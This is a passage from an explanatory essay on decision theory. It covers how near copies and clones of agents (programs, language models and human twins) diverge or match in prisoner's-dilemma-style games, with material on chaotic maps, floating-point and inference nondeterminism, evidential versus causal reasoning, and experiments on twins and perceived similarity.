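| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

After eight steps the numbers are on opposite sides of 0.5, so the agent takes and the copy sends.

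We can work out how fast the gap grows by writing each number between 0 and 1 as sin²θ for some angle θ. The rule then turns sin²θ into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle, and so doubles the difference between two angles. The gap between the numbers themselves grows less evenly and sometimes shrinks, but on average it doubles at each step.

A gap of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³, or about 0.86, after 33 steps. The numbers all lie between 0 and 1, so by then the gap is about as large as it can get. Each extra decimal place of measurement precision delays the divergence by only about 3.3 steps, so shrinking the original gap from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ delays it by about 33.

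The margin condition still holds for such a procedure, but *L* becomes enormous. One step of the map can multiply a gap by up to four, so the general bound for *n* steps is *L* = 4ⁿ, and the guaranteed margin soon becomes too small to be useful.

Other procedures shrink differences. If the rule replaces each number with the average of that number and 0.5, the gap halves at every step, and after 33 steps a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ shrinks to about 10⁻²⁰. So we can't tell from the initial gap alone how long two near copies will stay close.

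### Copying bits and measuring matter

None of this affects two programs with identical starting bits and identical inputs. They can run the logistic map forever and never differ, because doubling a gap of zero leaves it at zero. An ordinary computer stores about 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation, so after about fifty steps the computed numbers no longer follow the true sequence. But both programs make the same rounding errors, so their numbers still match.

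An operator can copy a digital agent by reading a finite string of ones and zeros, then check that the two strings are equal. Copying a person would require measuring positions, voltages and chemical concentrations, which no instrument can measure with perfect accuracy. Rummens and Cuypers mention this limit on finite predictors and also note that some quantities would take infinitely many digits to write down. A duplicate of a person would therefore be at best a near copy.

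A copy with tiny errors may still be good enough to predict a choice. Suppose some process in the brain doubled small differences a hundred times a second. Within about a third of a second, a duplicate accurate to ten digits would no longer resemble the original in the details of that process. But if the original loves soup and hates fish, the duplicate will probably order the soup too, because very different detailed states can lead to the same choice.

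A software agent loses some of its advantage when its inputs come from the physical world. Two robots may run identical programs, but their cameras will never record exactly the same light. The clone case therefore puts both agents in simulated rooms, where the inputs are digital too.

### When the order of addition changes the total

Even a fully digital agent's own arithmetic can introduce small differences. Computers usually store numbers with fractional parts in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An agent that sends when the total is at least 1,005 would take in the first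 case and send in the second.

Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals. The errors were all tiny, but they could change the decision of an agent that acts on whether the total is positive or negative, because its decision boundary is exactly at zero.

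Extra precision makes such errors smaller but does not remove them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a common 16-bit format with a 32-bit one. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a different order changed the 16-bit total but not the 32-bit one. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order changed both totals.

The order of addition can change even if nobody edits the sum. Ignatchenko (2016), in *Determinism*, explains that when a programmer writes *a* + *b* + *c*, one compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) may add *b* and *c* first, while another starts with *a* and *b*. Editing a nearby line can also lead the same compiler to change the order.

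For this reason, Ignatchenko distinguishes three kinds of determinism. The easiest to achieve is same-executable determinism, where one compiled version of a program always gives the same results for the same inputs. Same-platform determinism against minor changes also requires that if a small edit to the source code alters the results of an unedited part, another small edit can restore them. The hardest is cross-platform determinism, where a program gives the same results even when different compilers build it for different machines. For a large program, this is extremely difficult to nearly impossible. Some multiplayer games depend on it because they send only the players' inputs over the network, and each player's machine must compute the same game from them. According to Ignatchenko, most attempts to do this across platforms have failed.

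Two agents with the same source code aren't necessarily exact copies. If different compilers turn that source into different sequences of additions, the agents have slightly different decision procedures. An operator who wants an exact clone should copy the compiled program and run it on the same kind of machine.

#### Reruns of language models

Horace He measured this effect by asking a language model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. With sampling switched off, it always picks the token with the highest score, so no random bits are involved. He still got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches,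 whose size depends on traffic and affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When He switched to arithmetic routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds instead of 26. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduced the slowdown to between 4% and 17% per token. They also found that without a fix, changing only the load on the server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

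The prompt is therefore only a coarse description of the input. Xin and colleagues write the output as a function of the prompt, the model, the machine, the settings and the state of the batch, which is close to the broad definition of an input that the clone problem needs. Thinking Machines Lab similarly says that the server is deterministic if its input includes every user's requests, although it looks random to any one user. Reruns can also differ for reasons other than the batch. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a model whose reruns matched exactly at only 30% of positions until the researchers disabled one faulty routine.

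These experiments also test the margin condition. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices at 32,640 steps, processing each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top choice changed at 62 steps, all of them among the 1,405 where the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other.

In another experiment, they had a model answer each of 256 maths problems twice, once alone and once in a batch. The two runs disagreed at 197 of roughly 30,000 tokens, or about 0.65%. The answers averaged 119 tokens, so the formula for accumulated risk predicts that about 54% of them would differ somewhere, and the researchers measured 53.8%.

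Chu and colleagues tracked the gap between a model's stored state in a batch and in a reference run. Unlike differences under the logistic map, the gap stayed small and roughly level until the two runs chose different tokens, then jumped by a factor of at least twelve. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that after the first different token, almost none of the later tokens in most answers matched, position by position. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single crossing of the decision boundary leaves the two runs continuing different texts.

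An input can also change without anyone noticing. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a case found while comparing different chips. One model's standard template adds the current date to every prompt, so the prompts changed when the tests ran past midnight. The date alone caused up to 37.6% of the outputs to differ, which looked as if it were an effect of the chips.

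### Hats, rooms, lights and labels

Discussions of near copies in decision theory use more familiar differences. Suppose the operator gives one agent a blue hat and its copy a red one. In a camera image, this difference is far bigger than the one between 0.49996 and 0.50004. But hat colour doesn't affect the payoffs, so a procedure that compares payoffs will compute the same score in both rooms, and both agents will press the same button.

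The hats could affect the choice of an agent that uses colours to settle ties. Outside the game, an agent that writes whatever comes to mind on its whiteboard might write about its blue hat while its copy writes about a red one. Near copies can therefore differ in much of what they do and still make the same choice about the money.

#### Which side of the room

Suppose both agents are in one large room, and each can see whether it is on the left or the right. Each can then tell itself apart from its copy, and their choices are no longer guaranteed to match, because the procedure might send on the left and take on the right. In the prisoner's dilemma it probably won't, since both sides have the same buttons and payoffs.

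In the differing game, each player gets a point only if the two choose different sides of a penny. Two copies of a program that chooses heads on the left and tails on the right win every time. A difference in inputs that is irrelevant in one game can therefore decide the outcome of another.

An agent can want money for itself without knowing which of two copies it is, so the game can be a prisoner's dilemma even when the copies' inputs are exactly equal. Skalse (2018) suggests how in *Two agents can have the same source code*. Two copies of a program with the goal "gain resources" will compete if they share an environment, because each tries to gain resources for itself. One reader compared them to Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in their own wallet. "Me" refers to a different agent in each case, even though the code is the same.

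#### A light that shows the copy has chosen

Suppose a light comes on in the agent's room once its copy has pressed a button. The copy chose first, so it never saw a light. The light is a smaller visual difference than a hat, but it's much more likely to affect the choice. Some people who would cooperate without the light will see it, think that the copy's choice has already been made, and take the thousand.

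An agent that follows causal decision theory takes the thousand with or without the light. An evidential agent's choice depends on whether it thinks an agent that sees the light will act like one that doesn't. Suppose the procedure sends in the dark. Then either belief would turn out to be true. If the agent that sees the light believes it makes no difference, its own choice is still good evidence about the copy's, so it sends, and the two match. If it believes the light breaks the connection between their choices, its choice is no longer evidence about the copy's, so it takes the thousand, and the two differ.

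The light could also show *which* button the copy pressed. The agent might then see that its copy had sent the million, and still take the thousand. Exact copies can choose differently here because they have different inputs. But if each agent saw a true report of the other's choice before making its own, and both reports were the same, each agent would have to make the reported choice. This is another case of *P* = *f*(*P*), and for some procedures no such report could be true.

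#### Labels with different names

Labels can matter most when they determine whose interests an agent serves. Suppose both agents run a program that tries to get as much money as possible for the person named on a label, and one label names Alice while the other names Bob. In the prisoner's dilemma this may not change the choice, because the payoff table looks the same from Alice's side as from Bob's. But if the agents have to vote on which of the two people gets a $100 prize, this one-word difference in their inputs will lead one to vote for Alice and the other for Bob.

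A reader of Skalse's post, under the username cousin_it, argued that very smart agents would avoid this kind of conflict. Before an agent reads its label, it has the same inputs as its copy and reasons in the same way. At that point it could adopt a compromise that gives weight to both people's interests, and its copy would adopt the same one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that hasn't read its label is equally likely to be working for Alice or for Bob. It can compare rules for what to do once it knows:

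- If both agents send whatever their labels, each person gets $1,000,000.
- If both take whatever their labels, each person gets $1,000.
- If Alice's agent sends and Bob's takes, Alice gets nothing and Bob gets $1,001,000, for an average of $500,500.

The best rule on average is to send regardless of the label, but the agent may not be able to follow it. Another reader, Chris van Merwijk, pointed out that an agent may have to process some observations before it can change its goals, and may not even know that it has copies. If it has already read that it works for Bob, it may no longer want to give Alice's interests any weight.

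### Copies with little at stake

Near copies would probably start making different choices sooner if no real money were at stake. Suppose the operator lets them rehearse with play money. Neither has much reason to prefer one button, so each might choose by making up a sentence and counting its letters, or by spinning round with its eyes closed and pressing whichever button it sees first. A slightly different thought or a slightly faster spin would change the result. When the money is real, both agents have strong reasons to think about the payoffs, and those reasons favor the same choice for both.

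In terms of the margin condition, an agent with no reason to prefer either button has a score close to zero, so almost any difference in its inputs can change its action. A strong reason to prefer one button moves the score away from zero, so it takes a larger difference to change the action.

Larger payoffs don't always have this effect. If the operator doubles every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, the evidential agent still sends under the same conditions, because those conditions depend only on the ratio of the thousand to the million. An agent torn between two good arguments may also stay close to the boundary however much money is involved. Near copies make the same choice when the reasons clearly favour one action.

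A practice game is therefore poor evidence about the real one. Two agents that pressed different buttons half the time when playing for fun might still press the same one when a million dollars depends on it.

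## Predicting a near copy

An agent facing a near copy can't be certain that the two will act alike, but it may think this likely. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice, whichever choice the agent makes. On the evidential view, the agent should cooperate if *p* is above a threshold set by the payoffs. On the causal view, *p* makes no difference to what the agent should do.

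### How likely a match has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T > R > P > S, an agent that cooperates gets R if the other player matches it and S if not. An agent that defects gets P if the other player matches it and T if not. The evidential values are therefore

cooperate: *p*R + (1 − *p*)S
defect: *p*P + (1 − *p*)T.

Cooperating has the higher value when *p*(R − P) > (1 − *p*)(T − S), which rearranges to

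*p* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

R − P is how much better mutual cooperation is for a player than mutual defection. T − S is how much better it is to be the only defector than the only cooperator. Since T > R and P > S, the second difference is larger, so the threshold is always above one half.

Hofstadter paid his friends according to the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2), or about 0.714. If *p* is 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. If *p* is 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

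In the million-dollar game, T − S is $1,001,000 and R − P is $999,000, so the threshold is 0.5005, as Lewis's formula gave. It is this low only because the gift is a thousand times the amount a player can take. If each player could send only $2,000, the threshold would be 0.75, and at $1,250 it would be 0.9. Lewis also allows for an extra dollar mattering less to someone who is already rich. If the thousand is worth a hundredth as much to the agent as the million, the threshold rises to 0.505.

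#### When the two acts have different probabilities

The formula uses the same *p* for both acts, but the agent may think a match more likely if it defects than if it cooperates. As before, let *A* be the probability that the other player defects given that the agent does, and *B* the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does. Cooperating then has the higher evidential value when

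*B*(R − S) + *A*(T − P) > T − S.

In the million-dollar game, R − S and T − P are both a million, so only the average of *A* and *B* matters. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is 3*B* + 4*A* > 5, so *A* counts for more than *B*. If *A* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.5, the left side is 5.1 and the agent should cooperate. If *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.9, the average is the same, but the left side is 4.7 and the agent should defect.

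The difference also matters when an agent estimates *p* by counting how often two players have matched. Suppose each player defects 90% of the time, independently of the other. Their match rate is 0.82, well above 0.714. But because the choices are independent, neither is evidence about the other, which makes *A* 0.9 and *B* only 0.1. The left side of the condition is then 3.9, so even an evidential agent should defect. Something similar happened among Hofstadter's friends, where each defector matched thirteen of the other nineteen players and each cooperator matched only five.

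### Why the causal theorist ignores *p*

As in the twin case, the causal calculation uses only *q*, the probability that the other player cooperates, and keeps it the same for both acts. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains the agent two points if the other player cooperates and one if it doesn't, so the expected gain is

2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

So defecting is worth between one and two points more than cooperating, however alike the players are.

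This objection is harder to answer for near copies than for exact ones. A defender of cooperation can say that an exact copy can't act differently from the agent, so the agent can't hope to be the only defector. A near copy sometimes will act differently, so the agent could end up as the only defector, which is the outcome it would like best. The defender has to argue that the agent should still go by the odds of a match, even though its choice has no effect on the other player.

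The two theories disagree only when *p* is above the threshold, since both recommend defecting below it. Lewis says a pair might fall below it because the players are too different, because both tend to choose at random, or because the thousand is worth too much compared with the million.

### Where an estimate of *p* could come from

If the players are programs, an operator could run both on a thousand sample inputs and count how often they act alike. If they agree on 990, 0.99 seems a reasonable estimate of *p*, but only if the samples resemble the choice the agent now faces. Near copies tend to diverge when an input is close to a decision boundary, so the ten disagreements may all have been on such inputs. If the present choice is also close to a boundary, *p* could be only slightly above one half.

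Overall resemblance can therefore be misleading. Two programs might share 9,999 of their 10,000 lines but differ in the one that determines whether they use causal or evidential reasoning. They would make the same choice in almost every situation, but not in this one. Similarly, two sisters with the same upbringing may like the same food and vote for the same party but disagree about Newcomb's problem. Two strangers with nothing else in common may agree about it because they read the same book on decision theory and found it convincing.

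The evidential agent needs some common factor, such as shared code or training, that would tend to make the other player's choice vary with its own. It isn't enough that the two players are sure to do the same thing. An agent that always reasons causally will match a one-line program that always defects, but if the agent were to cooperate, the program would still defect, so *B* is zero.

#### One's own choice as evidence

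An agent that knows almost nothing about the other player can still treat its own choice as a sample of how similar players behave. Suppose it thinks they both belong to a group in which the share that would send the million is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then, whichever choice it makes, the probability that the other player makes the same one is 2/3. That is enough for an evidential agent to cooperate in the million-dollar game, but not when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

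The agent's own choice is weaker evidence about what others will do once it has seen some of them choose. After it has watched *n* members of the group, its own choice changes the probability that the next one sends by 1/(*n* + 3). In the million-dollar game, an evidential agent sends if this change is more than 0.001. It would therefore send even after watching 900 people take the thousand dollars and nobody send, because it would expect about $2,215 from sending and about $2,107 from taking. It would stop sending only after nearly a thousand observations. Some readers will see this as a reason to distrust evidential reasoning, but it may equally be a reason to distrust the assumption that every share of senders was equally likely to begin with.

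People seem to predict others' choices from their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes on a prisoner's dilemma in which players can also decline to play and get nothing. Mutual defection leaves both players worse off than not playing, so it only makes sense to play against someone who is likely to cooperate. Orbell and Dawes argued that cooperators would expect others to cooperate too, and so would play more often than defectors. In their 1993 experiment, the option not to play helped people who intended to cooperate and generally hurt people who intended to defect. Under some conditions the cooperators ended up ahead. The players who expected cooperation seemed to base this on their own tendency to cooperate rather than on insight into the other player.

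This kind of evidence is awkward to use because an agent that notices its inclination and then acts against it, as Scott Buresh did, loses that evidence.

### Learning from past play

An agent that has faced the same opponent many times could use past games to predict what the opponent will do. This works well if the opponent has stable habits. In some games, though, rational players can't learn to predict each other this way, however long they play.

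Foster and Young prove this for games like matching pennies in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). In their example, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails once a day. If the pennies match, B buys A an ice cream cone for two heads or a milkshake for two tails. If they differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on which penny is heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

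Foster and Young count a forecast as successful unless it gets the other player's odds badly wrong. If the prize were always a dollar, both players could choose heads half the time, and each would know the other's odds without knowing which side the other would choose next.

Suppose B has been alternating and chose heads yesterday. A expects tails today, so A chooses tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, B expects A to choose tails and so chooses heads. A's forecast is wrong because B predicted how A would act on it. Whenever both players' forecasts give them a definite best choice, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

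Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. A perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to that player. Suppose the first ten days lead B to think that A will choose heads with probability 0.127. B would then randomise only if B's liking for the four treats made heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. By any given day, only finitely many histories are possible, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts. If B's tastes could have been anything within some range, the chance that they make heads and tails exactly equal at one of those forecasts is zero. So on any given day, one or both of the players are predicting badly.

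This argument, which Foster and Young take from earlier work by James Jordan, assumes that the players care only about today's payoff. Players who think ahead are harder to analyze because they might use complicated conditional strategies that are predictable some of the time. Foster and Young prove that the result still holds for such players in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires the players to use all their options at random. A small random amount, drawn once before play begins, changes each payoff, and only the player who receives that payoff knows the amount. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, then with probability one, at least one of them never learns to predict. "Learning to predict" here means that the average squared error of a player's forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows for occasional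 bad forecasts.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player assumes that the other chooses heads with some fixed probability and tries to estimate it. Each player's best response will be heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, so neither will be using the fixed-probability strategy that the other assumes.

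The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who always defects is easy to predict. It also leaves open what an outsider could predict. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour may settle into a regular pattern even if the players never learn to predict the next move.

In both this failure and the regress that stops clones from simulating each other, each player's choice depends on what the other expects. But Foster and Young's players lack information, so they could fail even with unlimited computing power. They see only each other's actions, and don't know the payoffs that the other player's procedure takes as inputs. Someone who knew both procedures and all their inputs could work out every choice the players didn't randomise. An agent with a clone already has this information, but may not be able to finish the calculation before it has to choose.

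### Players that see how similar they are

Players might receive a measurement of how alike they are instead of inferring it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two people each submit a policy, a rule that will play on their behalf. Before acting, each policy receives a single number, possibly with some random error, that measures how differently the two policies make the present decision. A mediator could supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base. Either way, the policies learn much less than programs that read each other's full source code.

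In the simplest version, a policy consists of a threshold. It cooperates if the difference it receives is no larger than the threshold, and otherwise defects. The true difference between two policies is the difference between their thresholds, and each policy receives this number plus its own random error, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, the true difference is 0.25. The first policy cooperates when its error is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and the second cooperates when its error is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

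Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and both players submit a threshold of 1. Both policies always cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player lowers the threshold to 0.9, that player's policy defects 20% of the time, but the 0.1 gap between the thresholds also makes the other policy defect 10% of the time. A player always gains one point by defecting and always loses three when the other defects. The player who lowered the threshold gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so they get 2.9 instead of 3. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because it also creates a gap. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the signal is noisy.

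Any threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it, and lower thresholds produce less cooperation. If both submit 0.4, for example, each cooperates only 40% of the time. In other equilibria, both always defect.

The outcome also depends on how the error is distributed. Suppose the error follows a normal distribution and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. In equilibrium, both players choose the same threshold, which can't be higher than the value where the curve peaks, so neither can cooperate more than half the time.

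Even a causal decision theorist can have reason to submit a cooperative policy, as with programs that read each other's code, but may still object to the policy's final move.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with the right difference measure, the players can support the same range of outcomes as programs like CliqueBot, including lopsided ones where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two-thirds of the time. But the lopsided outcomes require a strange measure. It might assign no difference to the two intended policies even though they differ, and some difference to a policy and its own copy.

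The results are fairer with a more natural measure, one that treats both players alike, is lowest for copies, and doesn't reveal what a very different policy is doing. In symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed positive or negative amount to each payoff, the best equilibria then give both players the same payoff, roughly because a player who was getting less could switch to a copy of the other's policy.

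#### Training networks to cooperate

To find out whether software could learn to cooperate in this way, Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. A network cooperated by reproducing one complicated function and defected by reproducing another, though it could also do something in between. Each network scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns adjusting to score as high as possible against each other.

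Without any preparation, the networks learned to defect, with an average payoff of −5.257 over 26 runs. Cooperating only with similar players is worthwhile only if the other player already does the same, and a network is very unlikely to find that behaviour by chance.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defecting as it grew. The networks then trained against each other as before. In 26 of the 28 runs they ended up cooperating partially, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The two players' payoffs usually differed little, by about 0.04 on average.

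These networks weren't copies, because each began from different random numbers and went through its own preparation. They still cooperated by using a noisy measure of their similarity. They cooperated almost fully after the preparation, but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they began training against each other. The preparation may also work less well in practice, where an agent has to tell near copies apart from capable opponents trying to exploit it, which is much harder than telling them apart from random networks.

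### Experiments with twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to human copies. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. The results supported their prediction that closer relatives would cooperate more. Whether a pair was identical or fraternal was associated with both how often they cooperated and how well they sustained it.

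Several explanations have nothing to do with reasoning about copies. Twins may care about each other, in which case the money doesn't fully describe their payoffs. They also played several rounds, so they could reward cooperation and punish defection. Segal and Hershberger examined whether social closeness and similarity in IQ might explain the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no suggestion that twins cooperate because they accept the argument about replicas.

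The study is also mainly about how much twins cooperate rather than how often they match. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* comes closer to measuring *p*. It compared 53 pairs of identical twins, 85 pairs of fraternal twins and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", who are unrelated siblings of the same age. The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions once on their own and once while trying to give the same answer as their sibling. Identical twins agreed more often than the other two groups.

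There is some evidence of this for choices about money too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* describes a study that recorded the lowest offer each twin would accept. An identical twin's answer helped predict the other twin's, but a fraternal twin's didn't. So an identical twin could reasonably treat their own choice as some evidence about their sibling's. This doesn't show how strong the evidence would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because twins who reject the same low offers may not make the same choice about whether to cooperate.

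### Experiments on perceived similarity

People can also see a stranger as more or less similar to themselves. The psychologist Ilan Fischer has proposed that people follow the evidential rule with a single *p*, which he calls their perceived similarity to the other player.

In one experiment with 215 undergraduates, Fischer varied both the payoffs and how similar the other player seemed.

| Threshold | Cooperated when similarity was low | Cooperated when similarity was high |
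|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

As the rule predicts, people cooperated more when the other player seemed more like them and when the threshold was lower.

In a later experiment, players formed their own impressions of their partners. Pairs of students guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses. Each student could see only the last six of their partner's guesses. They then went to separate cubicles and played one game for real money. Of the 504 participants, 140 played a prisoner's dilemma. Among these, 73.6% cooperated when the threshold was 0.61 and 43.5% when it was 0.83. Players who rated their partner's thinking as similar to their own cooperated 64.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others.

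The effect of the threshold is weak evidence for the theory. A lower threshold means that cooperation is more rewarding or defection less tempting, and people might respond to that without thinking about similarity. The similarity ratings in the later experiment have a different problem, which is that the students gave them after choosing, though before learning what their partner had done. Someone who had just decided to cooperate might have been more likely to believe that their partner thought the same way. They would again be using their own choice as evidence, so the choice would have produced the rating.

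A University of Delaware thesis, *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, tested the theory with photographs. Participants rated 125 faces for similarity or trustworthiness, and a new group then said how likely they would be to cooperate with the person pictured in each of 54 trials. Both similarity and the threshold affected their answers, even after allowing for how trustworthy the faces looked. The theory also predicts that the effect of similarity depends on the threshold, but the thesis found no evidence of this. People may be nicer to those who seem like them without comparing any probability with a threshold.

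None of these experiments tests exact copies. Identical twins have different memories and surroundings, and students who agree about basketball may still disagree about money. A high rate of cooperation also does not show that either player's choice was good evidence about the other's.

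## Copies that flip coins

Some decision procedures choose partly at random. Random bits count as part of the input, but here it helps to write them separately:

*a* = *f*(*x*, *r*).

In this formula, *r* stands for the random bits an agent draws and *x* for everything else its action can depend on. Two copies with the same *x* act alike if they also have the same *r*, but may act differently if *r* differs. What an agent can predict about its clone therefore depends on where the clone's random bits come from.

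### Seeds, separate coins and public signals

Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A toy generator might multiply the previous number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. An agent that sends the million whenever the number is at least 8 would take twice and then send twice. A clone with the same seed would do the same. A clone with seed 2 would get 13, 4, 7 and 6, so it would send once and then take three times.

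The generator's latest number is stored in the agent's memory, so an operator who copies a running agent copies that number too. Machines that nobody meant to be copies can also share random numbers. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, report that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices generated the same "random" keys for logging in to remote computers. They also mention a survey of online security certificates that use RSA keys, which are products of large secret prime numbers. About 1 certificate in 172 had a key that shared a prime with another certificate's key, which is enough to break both keys.

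Clones have independent random bits if each has its own physical source, such as a Geiger counter next to radioactive material. They have a public signal if both can see the same random result, such as a coin toss that the operator shows on a screen in each room. For exact copies, a public signal works like a shared seed, because both feed the same result into the same procedure and therefore act alike, but outsiders may be able to see the signal too.

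A secret shared seed can help clones coordinate without becoming predictable to others. Suppose two clones win a point for choosing the same side of a penny, and an eavesdropper wins a prize for guessing which side. If the clones always choose heads, the eavesdropper soon learns to guess heads. If each clone tosses its own coin, the eavesdropper is right only half the time, but the clones also match only half the time. With a shared seed that the eavesdropper doesn't know, the clones always match and the eavesdropper still does no better than chance.

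### The chance of matching and the best guess

Let *p* now be the probability that an agent's procedure sends the million. If the agent and its clone draw independent bits, both send with probability *p* × *p*, and both take with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). The chance that they match is therefore

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Someone who has read the code but can't see the random bits should guess the more likely action. That guess is right with probability equal to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

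| Probability of sending | Chance that two clones match | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A clone that randomises never predicts the agent better than the code does, and usually predicts it worse. When the agent chooses "send" with probability *p* = 0.8, an observer who reads the code and always bets on "send" is right 80% of the time. An observer who runs one clone and bets that the agent will do the same is right 68% of the time, because the clone sometimes draws the unlikely action and the agent usually does not.

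When *p* is 0.5, even complete knowledge of the code is no help in predicting a single flip. It is a great help in predicting many. Over *n* independent flips, the share that come up "send" has a standard deviation, or typical distance from *p*, of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 10,000 fair flips, the standard deviation of the share of heads is √(0.25/10,000), or half a percentage point. The share will fall between 49.5% and 50.5% about two-thirds of the time, and between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. So an agent could accurately forecast its clone's total over a long series and still be unable to predict the clone's next choice better than chance.

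Predicting a copy's probabilities is a different task from predicting its action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with probability 1/3. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains nothing, while one who can also predict the robot's random number generator wins every round. Randomness hides a program's move from someone who reads its code only if the random draw happens after the reading. Suppose the robot's owner instead chooses at random between three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. The overall odds are the same, but anyone who reads the chosen robot's code knows its move.

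### What an agent learns from its own flip

If an agent knows *p*, it can't learn anything about its clone's result from its own, even though the two have identical code. If a fair coin lands heads in one room, that is no reason to expect heads from a fair coin in the other.

It's different if the agent doesn't know *p*, perhaps because its code arrives at *p* by a long calculation that the agent hasn't followed. Suppose it thinks *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of a match is then the average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)² over that range, which is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. An agent that finds itself sending should therefore think it 2/3 likely that its clone sends. A player who treats its own choice as a sample from an unknown group gets the same figure. A reader who calculated *p* would predict the clone correctly more often, 3/4 of the time on average, because that is the average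 of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

A more general formula shows what makes an agent's own action informative. If *m* is the agent's average estimate of *p* and *V* is the variance of that estimate, a standard measure of how uncertain it is, then the chance of a match is

*m*² + (1 − *m*)² + 2*V*.

When the agent knows *p*, *V* is 0 and only the coin formula is left. When *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, *m* is 1/2 and *V* is 1/12, which gives 2/3 again. If the agent knows that its procedure is deterministic but has no idea which action it will produce, *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, *V* is 1/4, and the chance of a match is 1. An agent's action is therefore evidence about its clone's action only to the extent that the agent is uncertain about their shared procedure, and uncertainty about the coin doesn't add to that evidence.

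The agent learns less from each new flip, like the player who has already watched others choose. If it initially considered every value of *p* equally likely and has sent 8 times out of 10, it should expect its clone to send with probability (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%.

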